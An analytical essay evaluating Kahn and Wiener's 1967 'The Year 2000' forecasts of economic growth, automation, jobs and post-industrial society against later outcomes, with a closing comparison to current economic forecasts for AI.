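# Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts of growth, automation and leisure in The Year 2000

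## The book and how it made its projections

Herman Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener published their book of forecasts, *The Year 2000: A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years*, in 1967. They expected output per person to keep rising until the end of the century. They also expected machines and computers to take over much of the work, and people to take part of the gain as free time. The richest countries would then become "post-industrial", with most people working in services and everyone assured a minimum income. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) ranked the book among the most famous and respected products of professional futurism.

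Kahn, born in 1922, had worked as a physicist and military analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, from 1948 to 1961, and had written *On Thermonuclear War*. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute. According to *O futuro entre o lazer e a alienação*, a study of *The Year 2000* by the Brazilian historian Andrioni (2019), the institute began as a military consultancy and later widened its interests. Wiener, a lawyer and political scientist eight years younger than Kahn, chaired its Research Management Council. Andrioni sees a commercial motive in their work on the future, because Hudson hoped to sell such studies to governments and multinational companies, and a future full of problems would create demand for advice.

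Much of the book came from papers for the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences created under the sociologist Daniel Bell. The full Commission first met in October 1965. Its early results filled the summer 1967 issue of the Academy's journal, *Daedalus*, titled *Toward the Year 2000*. In that issue, Bell described how the members divided the work. Kahn and his colleagues would write about "alternative worlds" and project population, output and literacy. Another group, which included the political scientist Fred Charles Iklé, would write about the weaknesses of forecasting. Kahn and Wiener's article in the issue, "The Next Thirty-Three Years", sets out their method in under thirty pages.

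### From long trends to a Standard World

Kahn and Wiener began with thirteen linked trends in Western society, which they called the "multifold trend". They thought most of these went back hundreds of years. In their account, culture becomes more worldly and secular (they borrowed the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin's word "Sensate"). Elites become middle-class, bureaucratic and meritocratic. Science accumulates, and organised research makes innovation routine. Industry spreads across the world, incomes rise and, "recently", leisure increases too. Population grows, farming and mining matter less, cities expand and schooling spreads. Weapons can kill more people, change speeds up, and all these trends reach more countries. A blog post, *The Year 2000* (2021), reproduces the book's version of the list, which adds manufacturing to the declining occupations.

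Kahn and Wiener judged all thirteen trends very likely to continue until 2000, though some might level off later. They were less sure about the individual trends. A few paragraphs later, they called it an open question whether the Sensate trend would last another thirty-three years, and they named the Reformation, Puritan England and Fascism as times when it had reversed. Leisure, which they marked with the word "recently", was the newest trend on the list, so it was the least reliable if a trend's age is a reason to trust it.

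Next, Kahn and Wiener grouped events into periods of thirty-three years and asked what a sensible observer would have projected at the start of each. In 1900 that observer would have seen a world dominated by the West, confident of progress and content with parliamentary government. The next thirty-three years brought the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, Communism, Fascism and the Great Depression. The period after that brought another world war, mass murder, decolonisation, the Cold War and the mass-consumption society. They conceded that probably nobody speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of this.

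After showing that two baselines had failed, Kahn and Wiener drew up a third. They were more confident in this one because they thought almost all governments, capitalist and Communist, were learning to keep their economies fairly stable and growing. Without that, they wrote, they would not have taken "such a sanguine view" of the future. Much of their projection depended on this premise, which had about twenty years of evidence behind it.

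Kahn and Wiener then set statistical baselines for population, literacy, energy, military strength and gross national product (GNP), the value of all goods and services that a country's residents produce in a year. For the ten largest economies, they projected a range for 2000 rather than a single figure. The American range was from under $5,000 to over $15,000 per head in 1965 dollars, with their best estimate near the top.

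From these materials Kahn and Wiener built the "surprise-free" projection, which adjusted simple extrapolations to fit theory and current expectations. Extrapolation alone gave a world population of about 7.2 billion in 2000, while their surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion. The projection was surprise-free because it left out war, revolution, famine, plague, despotism, new mass movements, a revival of Communism or Fascism, and Chinese growth of 10 per cent a year. It also left out "depression or economic stagnation". Kahn and Wiener allowed for slower growth within their ranges but assumed that it would not stop, so nobody can cite the projection as evidence that growth would continue.

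Kahn and Wiener acknowledged that their projection was artificial. They wrote that it would be very surprising if any thirty-three years passed without many political and technological surprises. They offered the projection to sceptics chiefly as "a norm for comparison and disagreement".

Kahn and Wiener's Standard World is their surprise-free projection with the details filled in, the future they considered "least improbable". They also described eight "canonical variations" on it. Two are more integrated worlds, one oriented to stability and the other to development. Three are more inward-looking, with Communism eroding, democratic morale eroding, or a dynamic Europe or Japan. The other three are in greater disarray, with Communism eroding, Communism dynamic, or a dynamic Europe or Japan.

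These variations all concern international politics. In every one, Kahn and Wiener assumed more or less sustained growth among the major nations, and even the worlds in disarray contain no large central war. The variations help a reader think about which powers might rise, but not about what would happen if growth stopped, or if people who earned enough to work less chose to buy more goods instead.

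### Five income classes and the post-industrial society

Kahn and Wiener sorted nations by income to describe where each would stand in 2000. They started from the observation, which they credited to Kenneth Boulding, Peter Drucker, John Maynard Keynes and others, that no large society had produced more than about $200 per person a year until the last two or three centuries. Industry raised output above that level, and they defined four more income classes above it.

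| Class | Yearly income per head |
|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | $50 to $200 |
| Partially industrialised or transitional | $200 to $600 |
| Industrial | $600 to perhaps $1,500 |
| Mass-consumption or advanced industrial | perhaps $1,500 to something over $4,000 |
| Post-industrial | something over $4,000 to $16,000 |

These limits are from Daedalus. Andrioni notes that in the book, the top of the post-industrial class is about $20,000. Neither ceiling seems to mark a change in how people live. The $16,000 figure is just above the best estimate for the United States in 2000, so Kahn and Wiener may simply have chosen it to fit the richest country they expected.

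The lower boundary matters more, and Kahn and Wiener did not set it by income alone. Japan, with under $1,000 per head, already looked to them like a mass-consumption society, while the Soviet Union, with about $1,500, seemed far from it. They treated the $4,000 line the same way. That income would probably be enough for Scandinavia or Britain, but it would not be enough for the Soviet Union, which wanted world power, for West Germany, which had a stronger tradition of economic striving, or for the United States, where people expected more affluence. On their account, a society becomes post-industrial when its people have enough by their own standards and can stop putting production first.

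Kahn and Wiener needed a qualification like this because American GNP per head was already about $3,560 in 1965, so a $4,000 threshold alone would have made the United States post-industrial within a few years of the book's publication. But the qualification makes the forecast harder to check. If people in a rich country go on striving, one can always reply that their expectations were higher than Kahn and Wiener had supposed.

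Kahn and Wiener ranked the United States, Japan, Canada, Scandinavia, Switzerland, France, West Germany, the Benelux countries and Britain among the "visibly" post-industrial nations of 2000. They put Italy, the Soviet Union, Poland, Israel and Australia in an "early" post-industrial group. They called the ranking "rather impressionistic" and declined to defend the order in detail.

What would life in such a country be like? In the article they gave these traits:

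- Income per head is about fifty times the pre-industrial level, with an effective floor under income and welfare.
- Most economic activity consists of services, either to farming, mining and industry ("tertiary" occupations) or to other services, as in government, the professions and non-profit bodies ("quaternary" occupations).
- Business firms are no longer the main source of innovation, intellectual institutions become central, and adults go on studying.
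- "Cybernation", the 1960s word for automation under computer control, is widespread, and all countries share a common technological base.
- Efficiency is no longer a primary consideration. Values built on work, achievement and the national interest erode, and more secular, humanistic and "perhaps self-indulgent" ones replace them.
- Social change has a typical "doubling time" of three to thirty years, though they did not explain what doubles.

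A statistician could have checked the income and the share of services in 2000, but honest observers could easily disagree about whether efficiency had stopped being a primary consideration. These traits do not include shorter working hours, which Kahn and Wiener worked out in the book.

Kahn and Wiener took the term "post-industrial" from Bell, crediting his "Notes on the Post-Industrial Society", published in the journal *The Public Interest* in the winter and spring of 1967. Bell's book *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society*, to which Andrioni traces the idea, did not appear until 1973. Bell had also presented the idea to the Commission at its October 1965 meeting, where he argued that universities, laboratories and research corporations would replace the business firm as the leading institutions. He named no income level and described this as the society of the twenty-first century.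 Kahn and Wiener kept his point about institutions, added an income level in dollars and expected the first post-industrial societies before 2000.

### Iklé, Nisbet and the limits of the caveats

In an article in the same issue of Daedalus, Iklé asked how anyone can tell a good prediction from a bad one. He argued that coming true is not enough, since plenty of trivial or useless predictions come true. He called the kind worth having a "guiding prediction," which compares the consequences of different courses of action so that people can choose between them. He distinguished it from predictions that entertain and from those that merely get someone past indecision. He illustrated the last kind with Buridan's ass, the donkey of medieval philosophy that starves because it cannot choose between two equal heaps of hay.

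Kahn and Wiener also used the example of the donkey that starves because it can't choose between equally good piles of hay. Many futures looked about equally probable to them, so to avoid the same indecision they had to choose almost arbitrarily and "to some extent 'make them up.'" By Iklé's standard, the Standard World is therefore largely a way of getting started. The eight variations don't offer guidance as they stand either, because Kahn and Wiener described states of the world without saying which policies would lead to which. They did avoid one error on Iklé's list, planning for a single future.

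His point about values seems to me the more damaging one for a forecast of growth and leisure.

Iklé wrote that a forecaster has to predict what people will want as well as what will happen. By 2000, more people might favour John Stuart Mill's "stationary state", an economy that no longer expands. Growth would then fall short of projections that assumed the 1967 trade-off between goods and leisure, and people would care less about the shortfall.

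Kahn and Wiener predicted a change in values, and they included the erosion of the work ethic among their post-industrial traits. In the article, though, they did not adjust their output figures for that change, and a country that cares less about work and efficiency may well produce less. In September 1968, a reviewer of the Commission's volume raised a similar point in The New York Review of Books. The reviewer read the projections as implying $16,000 to $64,000 a year for a family with two children, and doubted that ordinary market incentives would still fill the less attractive jobs.

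Iklé also noticed that the Commission's agenda was almost identical to that of the Great Society, the domestic programme President Johnson had announced a year earlier. He warned that forecasters give too much weight to recent evidence and recent troubles. The warning also applies to the growth projections. Growth was unusually good from 1952 to 1967, and according to Andrioni, Kahn and Wiener expected those rates to hold for another thirty-three years, until the new millennium.

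The sociologist Robert Nisbet (1968) rejected the whole enterprise of forecasting in *The Year 2000 and All That*, an essay for *Commentary*. He argued that trends are patterns historians pick out afterwards. An event does not cause another just by coming before it, and he thought Kahn's clusters of events would look just as logical in reverse order. He also held that no forecaster can escape "the Random Event, the Maniac, the Prophet, and the Genius". Forecasters claimed to deal only with changes that did not depend on these, but Nisbet replied that there were no such changes, or none worth looking at.

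Kahn and Wiener's caveat about surprises does not answer Nisbet's objection. They granted that surprises would come but assumed that something worth knowing remained once they had set these aside, which Nisbet denied. Their own lists for 1900 to 1966 are good evidence for his view. Still, he probably claimed too much. By Kahn and Wiener's account, industrialisation and urban growth were centuries-old trends that had outlasted two world wars and a depression. Nisbet himself allowed that one can safely predict that institutions such as schools will persist. Totals such as population and output are harder to predict than that, but easier than the upheavals he had in mind. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books similarly found Kahn and Wiener's GNP and population projections interesting, but dismissed their list of a hundred technical innovations as amusement because they showed no reasoning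 for it.

Kahn and Wiener included caveats but gave no rule for telling an ordinary error from a surprise, so a defender can blame almost any miss on an event they had excluded. Bell had suggested a better use for such forecasts at the October 1965 meeting, according to Daedalus. He called them a "prospective experiment", in which forecasters would write down the future they expected and later generations would compare it with the real one and look for whatever had intervened. For this forecast, they would have to examine growth, automation and shorter hours separately, because each could go wrong for its own reasons.

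## Growth of output and productivity

The forecasts about work and leisure depend on growth, because people can work fewer hours without losing income only if each hour produces more. A country's GNP equals the number of workers, times the annual hours each one works, times output per hour, or labour productivity. GNP's annual growth rate is roughly the sum of the three factors' growth rates. If the workforce grows by 1 per cent, annual hours per worker fall by half a per cent and productivity rises by 3 per cent, GNP grows by about 3.5 per cent.

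Kahn and Wiener, in *The Next Thirty-Three Years*, put American GNP in 1965 at about $692 billion, or $3,560 for each of 195 million people. Their range for 2000 runs from under $5,000 to over $15,000 per head, or from less than $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in total. Their best estimate combined a GNP close to the top of the range with fairly moderate population growth. Over thirty-five years, the upper figures require annual growth of about 5.1 per cent in total and 4.2 per cent per head, and the lower figures require about 2.2 and 1.0 per cent. At the lower total rate the economy roughly doubles by 2000, and at the higher rate it grows almost sixfold.

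### What the best estimate required

Veal (2009), in *The Elusive Leisure Society*, quotes the book's figures for annual hours. A more or less full-time American worker worked about 2,000 hours a year in the 1960s, and post-war trends would reduce that to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000. In one of Kahn and Wiener's scenarios, the figure is 1,600. Veal infers that they expected productivity to grow by 3 per cent a year, though they did not say so clearly. That was close to recent experience, since productivity in American business outside farming grew by nearly 3 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, according to *Précis* (2000), a column in the US government's journal of labour statistics.

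The article's nearest guide to the size of the workforce is population. Kahn and Wiener's ranking of countries puts the United States population at 320 million in 2000, which implies growth of about 1.4 per cent a year. If the same share of people work as in 1965 and productivity grows by 3 per cent a year, GNP in 2000 comes to about $3,200 billion ($10,000 per head) if annual hours stay at 2,000, or about $2,600 billion ($8,000 per head) if they fall to 1,600.

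Neither result is near the top of the range. Reaching $15,000 per head would have required productivity growth of 4.2 per cent a year for thirty-five years with no cut in hours, or nearly 5 per cent with a working year of 1,600 hours. Growth of 3 per cent would have been enough if the share of the population at work had also risen by half. The top figures also imply a smaller population than the one in the ranking, since a GNP of $4,000 billion at $15,000 per head means about 267 million people. With 320 million, the same GNP is only $12,500 per head, and even that would have required productivity growth of about 3.7 per cent a year with no cut in hours.

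So the best estimate assumed that growth would accelerate markedly. Andrioni says the projections were based on the good growth of 1952 to 1967, but that growth doesn't justify assuming an acceleration. In *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II*, the economic historian Fogel (2005) put the long-run growth of income per head in the leading economies at about 1.9 per cent a year. Western Europe managed about 3.8 per cent in the post-war boom, helped by reconstruction aid and by technology it could copy. Kahn and Wiener's upper figure assumed that the United States would grow faster than this for more than a generation, although it had no richer economy to catch up with.

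Kahn and Wiener had one reason to expect growth to accelerate. In their list of a hundred likely innovations, they singled out cybernation as the kind that brings "a general and significant increase in productivity". The top of their growth range therefore seems to depend partly on their automation forecast.

### Where American output stood in 2000

The easiest way to compare the outcome with the forecast is to take the 1965 figure and multiply it by the growth of real output since then. Real American GDP grew by 3.1 per cent a year between 1963 and 1994, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Expanding the Nation's Productive Capacity*. At that rate, $692 billion in 1965 becomes about $2,000 billion in 2000. Fogel's figures show GDP in 1999 at 5.07 times its 1950 level, which is about 3.4 per cent a year and gives about $2,200 billion. The lower estimate leaves out the boom of the late 1990s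 and the higher one includes the fast growth of the early 1950s, so the true figure probably lies between them. (For the United States, GDP and GNP differ very little.)

| United States in 2000, in 1965 dollars | Lower figures | Approximate outcome | Upper figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | under $1,500 billion | $2,000 to $2,200 billion | nearly $4,000 billion |
| Growth per year | 2.2% | 3.1 to 3.4% | 5.1% |
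| GNP per head | under $5,000 | $7,200 to $7,900 | over $15,000 |
| Growth per head per year | 1.0% | 2.0 to 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Population | about 300 million | 281 million | about 267 million |

The outcome falls inside the range, about a quarter of the way up, and is little more than half the best estimate. It is far above the $4,000 at which Kahn and Wiener's post-industrial class begins. The exact dollar figures are only a rough guide, because measured growth depends on which year's prices statisticians use as weights. The Minneapolis Fed found that an alternative index put growth between 1987 and 1993 about 0.2 percentage points a year below the official rate.

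Slow productivity growth accounts for more than all of the shortfall. Veal puts the rise in productivity up to the end of the century at only 85 per cent, while the upper figures required over 300 per cent if hours and the share of people at work stayed the same. If only productivity had changed, an 85 per cent rise would have brought GNP per head to about $6,600. The actual figure was higher because a larger share of Americans had jobs, which more than made up for any fall in hours per worker. On these estimates, total hours worked per head of population rose by between 9 and 19 per cent. The population was also about 5 per cent larger than the upper figures imply. If Kahn and Wiener also expected shorter hours, their forecast required still faster productivity growth, and actual productivity fell further short of it.

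Stagnation, which Kahn and Wiener had excluded as a surprise, does not explain the error, because the economy tripled in thirty-five years despite a poor 1970s. A forecaster in 1965 who ignored the post-war boom and applied Fogel's long-run growth rate of 1.9 per cent would have predicted about $6,900 per head, much closer to the actual figure than $15,000.

### The slowdown after 1973

American productivity grew by only about 1 per cent a year in the two decades after 1973, as *Précis* records, and then by 2.5 per cent in 1996 and 2.3 per cent in 1998. Economists still disagree about why growth slowed after 1973.

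The rise in oil prices in 1973 and 1974 could explain the timing of the slowdown, since it made much energy-hungry equipment uneconomic. But oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s, and productivity growth didn't recover for another ten years. A second explanation is that the causes of the boom had run out. Fogel lists among the causes lower trade barriers, successful economic policy, a plentiful supply of labour and the chance to rebuild with newer technology. Most of these could raise growth only for a time, though several explain Europe's boom better than America's. The economist Robert Gordon similarly argues that by about 1970 industry had exploited most of the potential of electricity, the internal combustion engine and modern chemistry, and that no advance of the same size followed.

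The journalist Gilbert Burck had given another reason in *Fortune* in 1970, before the slowdown began. As Veal recounts, Burck argued that the time people save in making goods goes into providing services, where output per hour is harder to raise. All the growth in the American labour force between 1968 and 2007 was in services. Kahn and Wiener expected both a large shift to quaternary occupations and very fast growth in those decades, and Burck's argument suggests that the two are hard to reconcile. However, the shift to services was gradual, so it can't explain a sudden break in 1973. Statisticians may undercount what services produce, but that can't explain the break either unless the undercount grew that year.

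Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses would use computers everywhere, but the productivity gains they expected from this did not appear for more than twenty years. The economist Robert Solow remarked on the delay in 1987, when firms were investing heavily in information technology but measured productivity was growing slowly. Productivity growth revived in the late 1990s, which suggests that part of the gain was late, but it only returned to roughly its earlier rate.

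### Japan, the Soviet Union and China

Kahn and Wiener correctly expected a "second rise of Japan" and placed it among the visibly post-industrial countries of 2000. By Fogel's figures, Japan's GDP in 1999 was sixteen times its 1950 level, compared with five times for the United States. In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) went further and thought Japan would probably pass the United States in GNP per head by 1985, though not in total GNP. At market exchange rates, Japan moved ahead per head in the late 1980s and stayed there for some years. Adjusted for purchasing power, it never passed the United States, and its growth slowed in the 1990s.

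They misjudged the Soviet Union more seriously. They put it in their "early" post-industrial group, with 350 million people, because they believed that Communist governments too were learning to keep their economies growing. Many others thought the same. Fogel recalls that economists in the 1960s and 1970s made a game of guessing when Soviet income per head would overtake American, wrongly assuming that the Soviet Union had faster long-term growth. By 2000 the Soviet Union had been gone for eight years. The surprise-free projection excluded upheavals such as its collapse, but the Soviet economy had already been slowing for years, and the forecasters' ranges were supposed to allow for slow growth.

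But Kahn and Wiener underestimated China's growth. They expected the country to be only partly industrialised in 2000, at $200 to $600 per head. They had ruled out growth of 10 per cent a year as a surprise, but the trend from 1980 was nearly 10 per cent, according to World Bank data in The Globalist's *The U.S.-China Race*.

Kahn and Wiener did better with China's neighbours. They noted that Chinese-influenced economies outside China seemed able to sustain growth of about 8 per cent. Fogel's figures for 1950 to 1999 work out at about 8.2 per cent a year for Taiwan, 7.6 for Singapore and 7.0 for Hong Kong. Fogel wrote that economists had not foreseen this growth and that many still thought it a fluke in the 1970s, so Kahn and Wiener deserve some credit. His conclusion that post-war forecasts had been uniformly too pessimistic is fair for Asia, but "uniformly" is too strong if one counts Kahn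 and Wiener's forecasts for the United States or the overtaking games Fogel describes.

### Kahn's revisions in the 1970s

Kahn revised his long-run forecast before his near-term one. In September 1974, a year after the productivity slowdown began, he and Martel noted that world output had grown by about 5 per cent a year from 1950 to 1970. They expected growth of up to perhaps 6 per cent a year for the next decade, barring an extreme depression or extended recession, "both of which are possible". They expected the rate to decline for a century or two after 1985, so that output would follow a flattened S-curve. They projected world output of about $10 trillion in 1985 and $15 to $20 trillion in 2000, in 1974 dollars, which implies annual growth of 2.7 to 4.7 per cent over the fifteen years.

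Kahn and his colleagues later expected growth to slow because people were affluent, safe, urban and middle-class. They did not expect shortages or pollution to stop it, although the Club of Rome had warned of this in *The Limits to Growth*. Their view made Kahn's figures consistent with his account of post-industrial values, which the 1967 projections of output had ignored. By the end of the decade he had also lowered his estimate of how far output would grow. In *Introduction to World Economic Development*, he thought it feasible for world output to grow a hundredfold or more, but expected it to level off at perhaps twenty or thirty times its size then.

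The actual slowdown came too early to fit this explanation. World growth fell during the decade when Kahn expected it to peak. In the United States, the slowdown was in output per hour, whereas people who had lost interest in getting richer would more likely have worked fewer hours.

### Growth forecasts for AI

Current AI forecasts use the same three factors but treat the number of workers differently. In Kahn and Wiener's arithmetic, population limits the workforce. If AI systems can do a worker's job, a firm can add the equivalent of more workers by buying computing power, and population is no longer the limit.

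Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built this possibility into *GATE* (2025), an economic model whose assumptions users can change. In the model, investment buys computing power, which, with better algorithms, allows AI to take over more tasks. Automation raises output, which funds more investment. The costs of adjusting investment quickly slow this loop. The model's account of growth is also "semi-endogenous", meaning that research produces new ideas but ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research effort. AI could supply that effort too. If AI comes to perform nearly all tasks, a loop of this kind can push growth far above anything Kahn and Wiener considered.

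The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a very different result in 2024. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on that work. In round numbers close to his, if AI affects 5 per cent of the work by value and makes it 15 per cent cheaper, the economy produces about 0.75 per cent more from the same inputs after a decade. He based his estimate of the savings on experiments with early chatbots and writing tools, which are far weaker than today's systems.

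Better tools would raise Acemoglu's estimate, but the main disagreement is over the share of tasks automated. He fixed that share for the decade, whereas in GATE it grows with investment. If it can approach the whole economy, small yearly gains are unlikely. If people must still do some necessary tasks, even fully automating the others brings only a limited gain, because the remaining human work limits total output. Economists call this the "weak-link" argument.

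In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI tools affected software developers' output. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Commits, which are recorded sets of code changes, rose by 40 per cent with the first generation, by 140 per cent once developers added the second and by 180 per cent with all three.

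The gains shrank at every later stage. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced about seventeen times as many lines of code but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. People still had to review the changes and decide what to release. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

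Demirer and colleagues summarise the bottleneck as an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. The number measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and zero would mean not at all. To see how strict 0.25 is, take a stage of production that begins with equal amounts of AI-written code and human review, each with the same weight:

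$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A is the code, $H$ is the review, and the exponent $-3$ follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent.

This is good evidence against inferring economic growth from the speed of a single task, but weaker evidence about AI's eventual effect. The study is observational, relies mostly on public projects and leaves out software that firms write for their own use. The bottleneck also moves as the tools improve. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues expect further gains to depend on whether AI can produce code that needs less review or take over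 later stages.

National statistics show a modest improvement so far. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised American productivity growth in the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. Growth averaged 2.1 per cent in 2025, according to Bureau figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. That is about twice the rate of the two decades after 1973 but below that of 1948 to 1973. The cycle began before most firms had generative AI, so we can't tell from these averages how much of the improvement comes from it.

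## Automation and jobs

In Daedalus and again in the book, Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they expected before 2000. Five of them bear directly on work that employers paid people to do in 1967:

- general use of automation and cybernation in management and production (number 28);
- automated grocery and department stores (54);
- automated credit, audit and banking systems that work in real time (57);
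- pervasive business use of computers to store, process and retrieve information (74);
- computers as professional assistants in translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and design and, to some degree, as "a general intellectual collaborator" (76).

Kahn and Wiener put number 28 among twenty-five "controversial" innovations that governments might want to restrain, alongside nuclear explosives for mining and new propaganda techniques. They worried, among other things, that these innovations might bring change too violent for smooth adjustment. The other four entries come from the second half of the list, which they included partly to show how easy such a list was to fill.

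Andrioni reports that Kahn and Wiener also expected automation to reach the work of teachers, lawyers and doctors. They expected managers, entrepreneurs, craftsmen and artists to gain status because their skills take so long to learn. That reason is odd, since doctors and lawyers also train for years.

### How the hundred innovations turned out

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities scored Kahn and Wiener's list. They used a five-point scale on which 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong, and 5 roughly "what were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent passed. The rule is fairly strict, since a forecast that got a 2 from seven judges and a 3 from the eighth would fail.

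About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, while no other field got above half. Albright attributes this to computing's long trends of rising capability and falling cost, which a forecaster in 1967 could extend. The panel rated business computing among the four best forecasts on the list, and two of the four worst were about human hibernation.

The automation forecasts were more accurate than the overall score suggests, though some came true late. By 2000 banks had cash machines and electronic card payments. Shops had bar-code scanners, but people still worked the tills and filled the shelves. No computer could yet serve as a general intellectual collaborator. Language models took on that role in the 2020s, more than twenty years later than forecast.

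Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a "responsible opinion" giving each of their hundred innovations a great likelihood of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. Untrained people answering general-knowledge questions are also overconfident, but they are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they claim to be 90 per cent sure.

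Muehlhauser concedes that a milder reading is possible, in which Kahn and Wiener meant only that most of the hundred innovations had a "great likelihood", which might be anything from 65 to 90 per cent. But even if every innovation had only a 65 per cent chance, about 65 should have come true. He prefers the harsher reading because Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds of between one to five and five to one. The top of that range is 83 per cent, so the main hundred should all have been likelier than that.

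Muehlhauser also grants that many entries are vague, that Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict particular things, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same entries were. The Daedalus article adds to the ambiguity by describing the entries as "areas in which technological innovation will almost certainly occur", since some innovation in weather forecasting or building materials was very likely. Muehlhauser's conclusion still seems right for the list as a whole, but it is much weaker for computing, where the success rate of 80 per cent is not far below the confidence he attributes to Kahn and Wiener.

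Recent AI forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

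Albright's lesson fits Todd's errors well. Todd had seen progress speed up in 2024, but he set many of his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one, and the faster trend continued. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Similarly, the computers Kahn and Wiener forecast arrived without the mass unemployment that others feared.

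### Two million jobs a year

The fear of automation was already old in 1967. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted in 1949 that automation would bring "a decade or more of ruin and despair". *Automation*, a sceptical essay in the journal *Left and Right*, noted that the catastrophe was at least seventeen years overdue and that people were still predicting it.

In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists called the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum on cybernation, new weapons and civil rights. They argued that machines would soon produce abundance with little human labour, so wages could no longer distribute income and the government should guarantee everyone an income as a right. An essay in The New York Review of Books summarised their economic case in three claims: cybernation was a radical break with earlier mechanisation,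 technical change was accelerating, and these changes were already causing high unemployment. It also noted that unemployment had just fallen below 5 per cent for the first time since 1957.

US unemployment continued to fall, to about 3.5 per cent in 1969, after a large tax cut in 1964 and rising spending on the Vietnam War. Businesses kept automating in those years, but they needed more workers because their customers were spending more.

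A commission that Congress had set up to study automation, whose members included Daniel Bell and Robert Solow, concluded in its 1966 report that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It held that total unemployment depended on whether spending grew fast enough, while technology had more effect on which people lost their jobs. If productivity rises by 3 per cent a year and the workforce by 1.5 per cent, sales have to grow by about 4.5 per cent a year, or working hours have to fall, to keep everyone employed. The commission did not think the market would provide for everyone, and it recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people who could not find other work.

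Kahn and Wiener's argument is close to the commission's. As Andrioni summarises it, they thought automation might eliminate about two million American jobs a year and would spread beyond factories to places such as post offices and homes. They also expected the post-industrial economy to create new jobs, but saw a danger that public policy would fail to open up enough of them and to keep the economy growing.

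Two million jobs a year is roughly what ordinary productivity growth implies. About 74 million Americans had jobs in 1967. If output per worker rises by 3 per cent, 2.2 million fewer people can produce the same output. Other estimates were far lower because they counted fewer kinds of work. Commentary's *Automation and the State* gives a figure of 200,000 jobs a year and notes that the figure excludes file clerks and accountants.

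A loss of two million jobs a year adds up to 66 million over thirty-three years, or nearly nine in ten of the jobs that existed in 1967. Yet about 137 million Americans had jobs in 2000, 63 million more than in 1967, and unemployment averaged 4.0 per cent. If two million jobs were lost each year, the economy must have created nearly 130 million over the period. Productivity grew more slowly than Kahn and Wiener expected, but the workforce was much larger, so the same calculation still gives a little under two million jobs lost a year.

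Kahn and Wiener were right that automation on this scale need not cause mass unemployment. They were also right that this depended on policy, since US unemployment rose above 10 per cent in 1982, when the Federal Reserve kept interest rates very high to stop inflation.

Overall job figures obscure losses among particular groups. Mother Jones' *Will there be a job for me in the new Information Age?* reports that American factories lost 1.6 million blue-collar jobs between 1953 and 1962, and that the losses fell hardest on Black men, who held many of the unskilled jobs. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one fell from about 97 per cent in 1967 to about 92 per cent in 2000, and is about 89 per cent now. This decline has lasted through booms as well as recessions. Automation is only one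 of several likely causes, along with trade, disability and poor health.

### The shift to quaternary occupations

Kahn and Wiener expected many of the new jobs to be in quaternary occupations, whose workers, such as an auditor who checks a law firm's accounts, mostly serve other service workers. They thought there would "undoubtedly be a large shift" to this work, much of it in government and non-profit organizations.

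Recent experience supported them. The Commentary essay breaks down the growth in American non-farm jobs between 1957 and 1963. Governments directly created 46 per cent of the new jobs, while government purchases accounted for 19 per cent and non-profit institutions for 16 per cent. Full-time jobs that private industry created on its own made up only 5 per cent.

No statistical office sorts jobs by Kahn and Wiener's definition, and some jobs fit it badly. A nurse, for instance, mostly serves patients rather than other service workers. The nearest substitutes are three broad groups in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll counts.

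| Share of American non-farm jobs | 1967 | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 27% | 13% | 8% |
| Government | 17% | 16% | 15% |
| Private education and health | 6% | 12% | 17% |
| Professional and business services | 7% | 13% | 14% |

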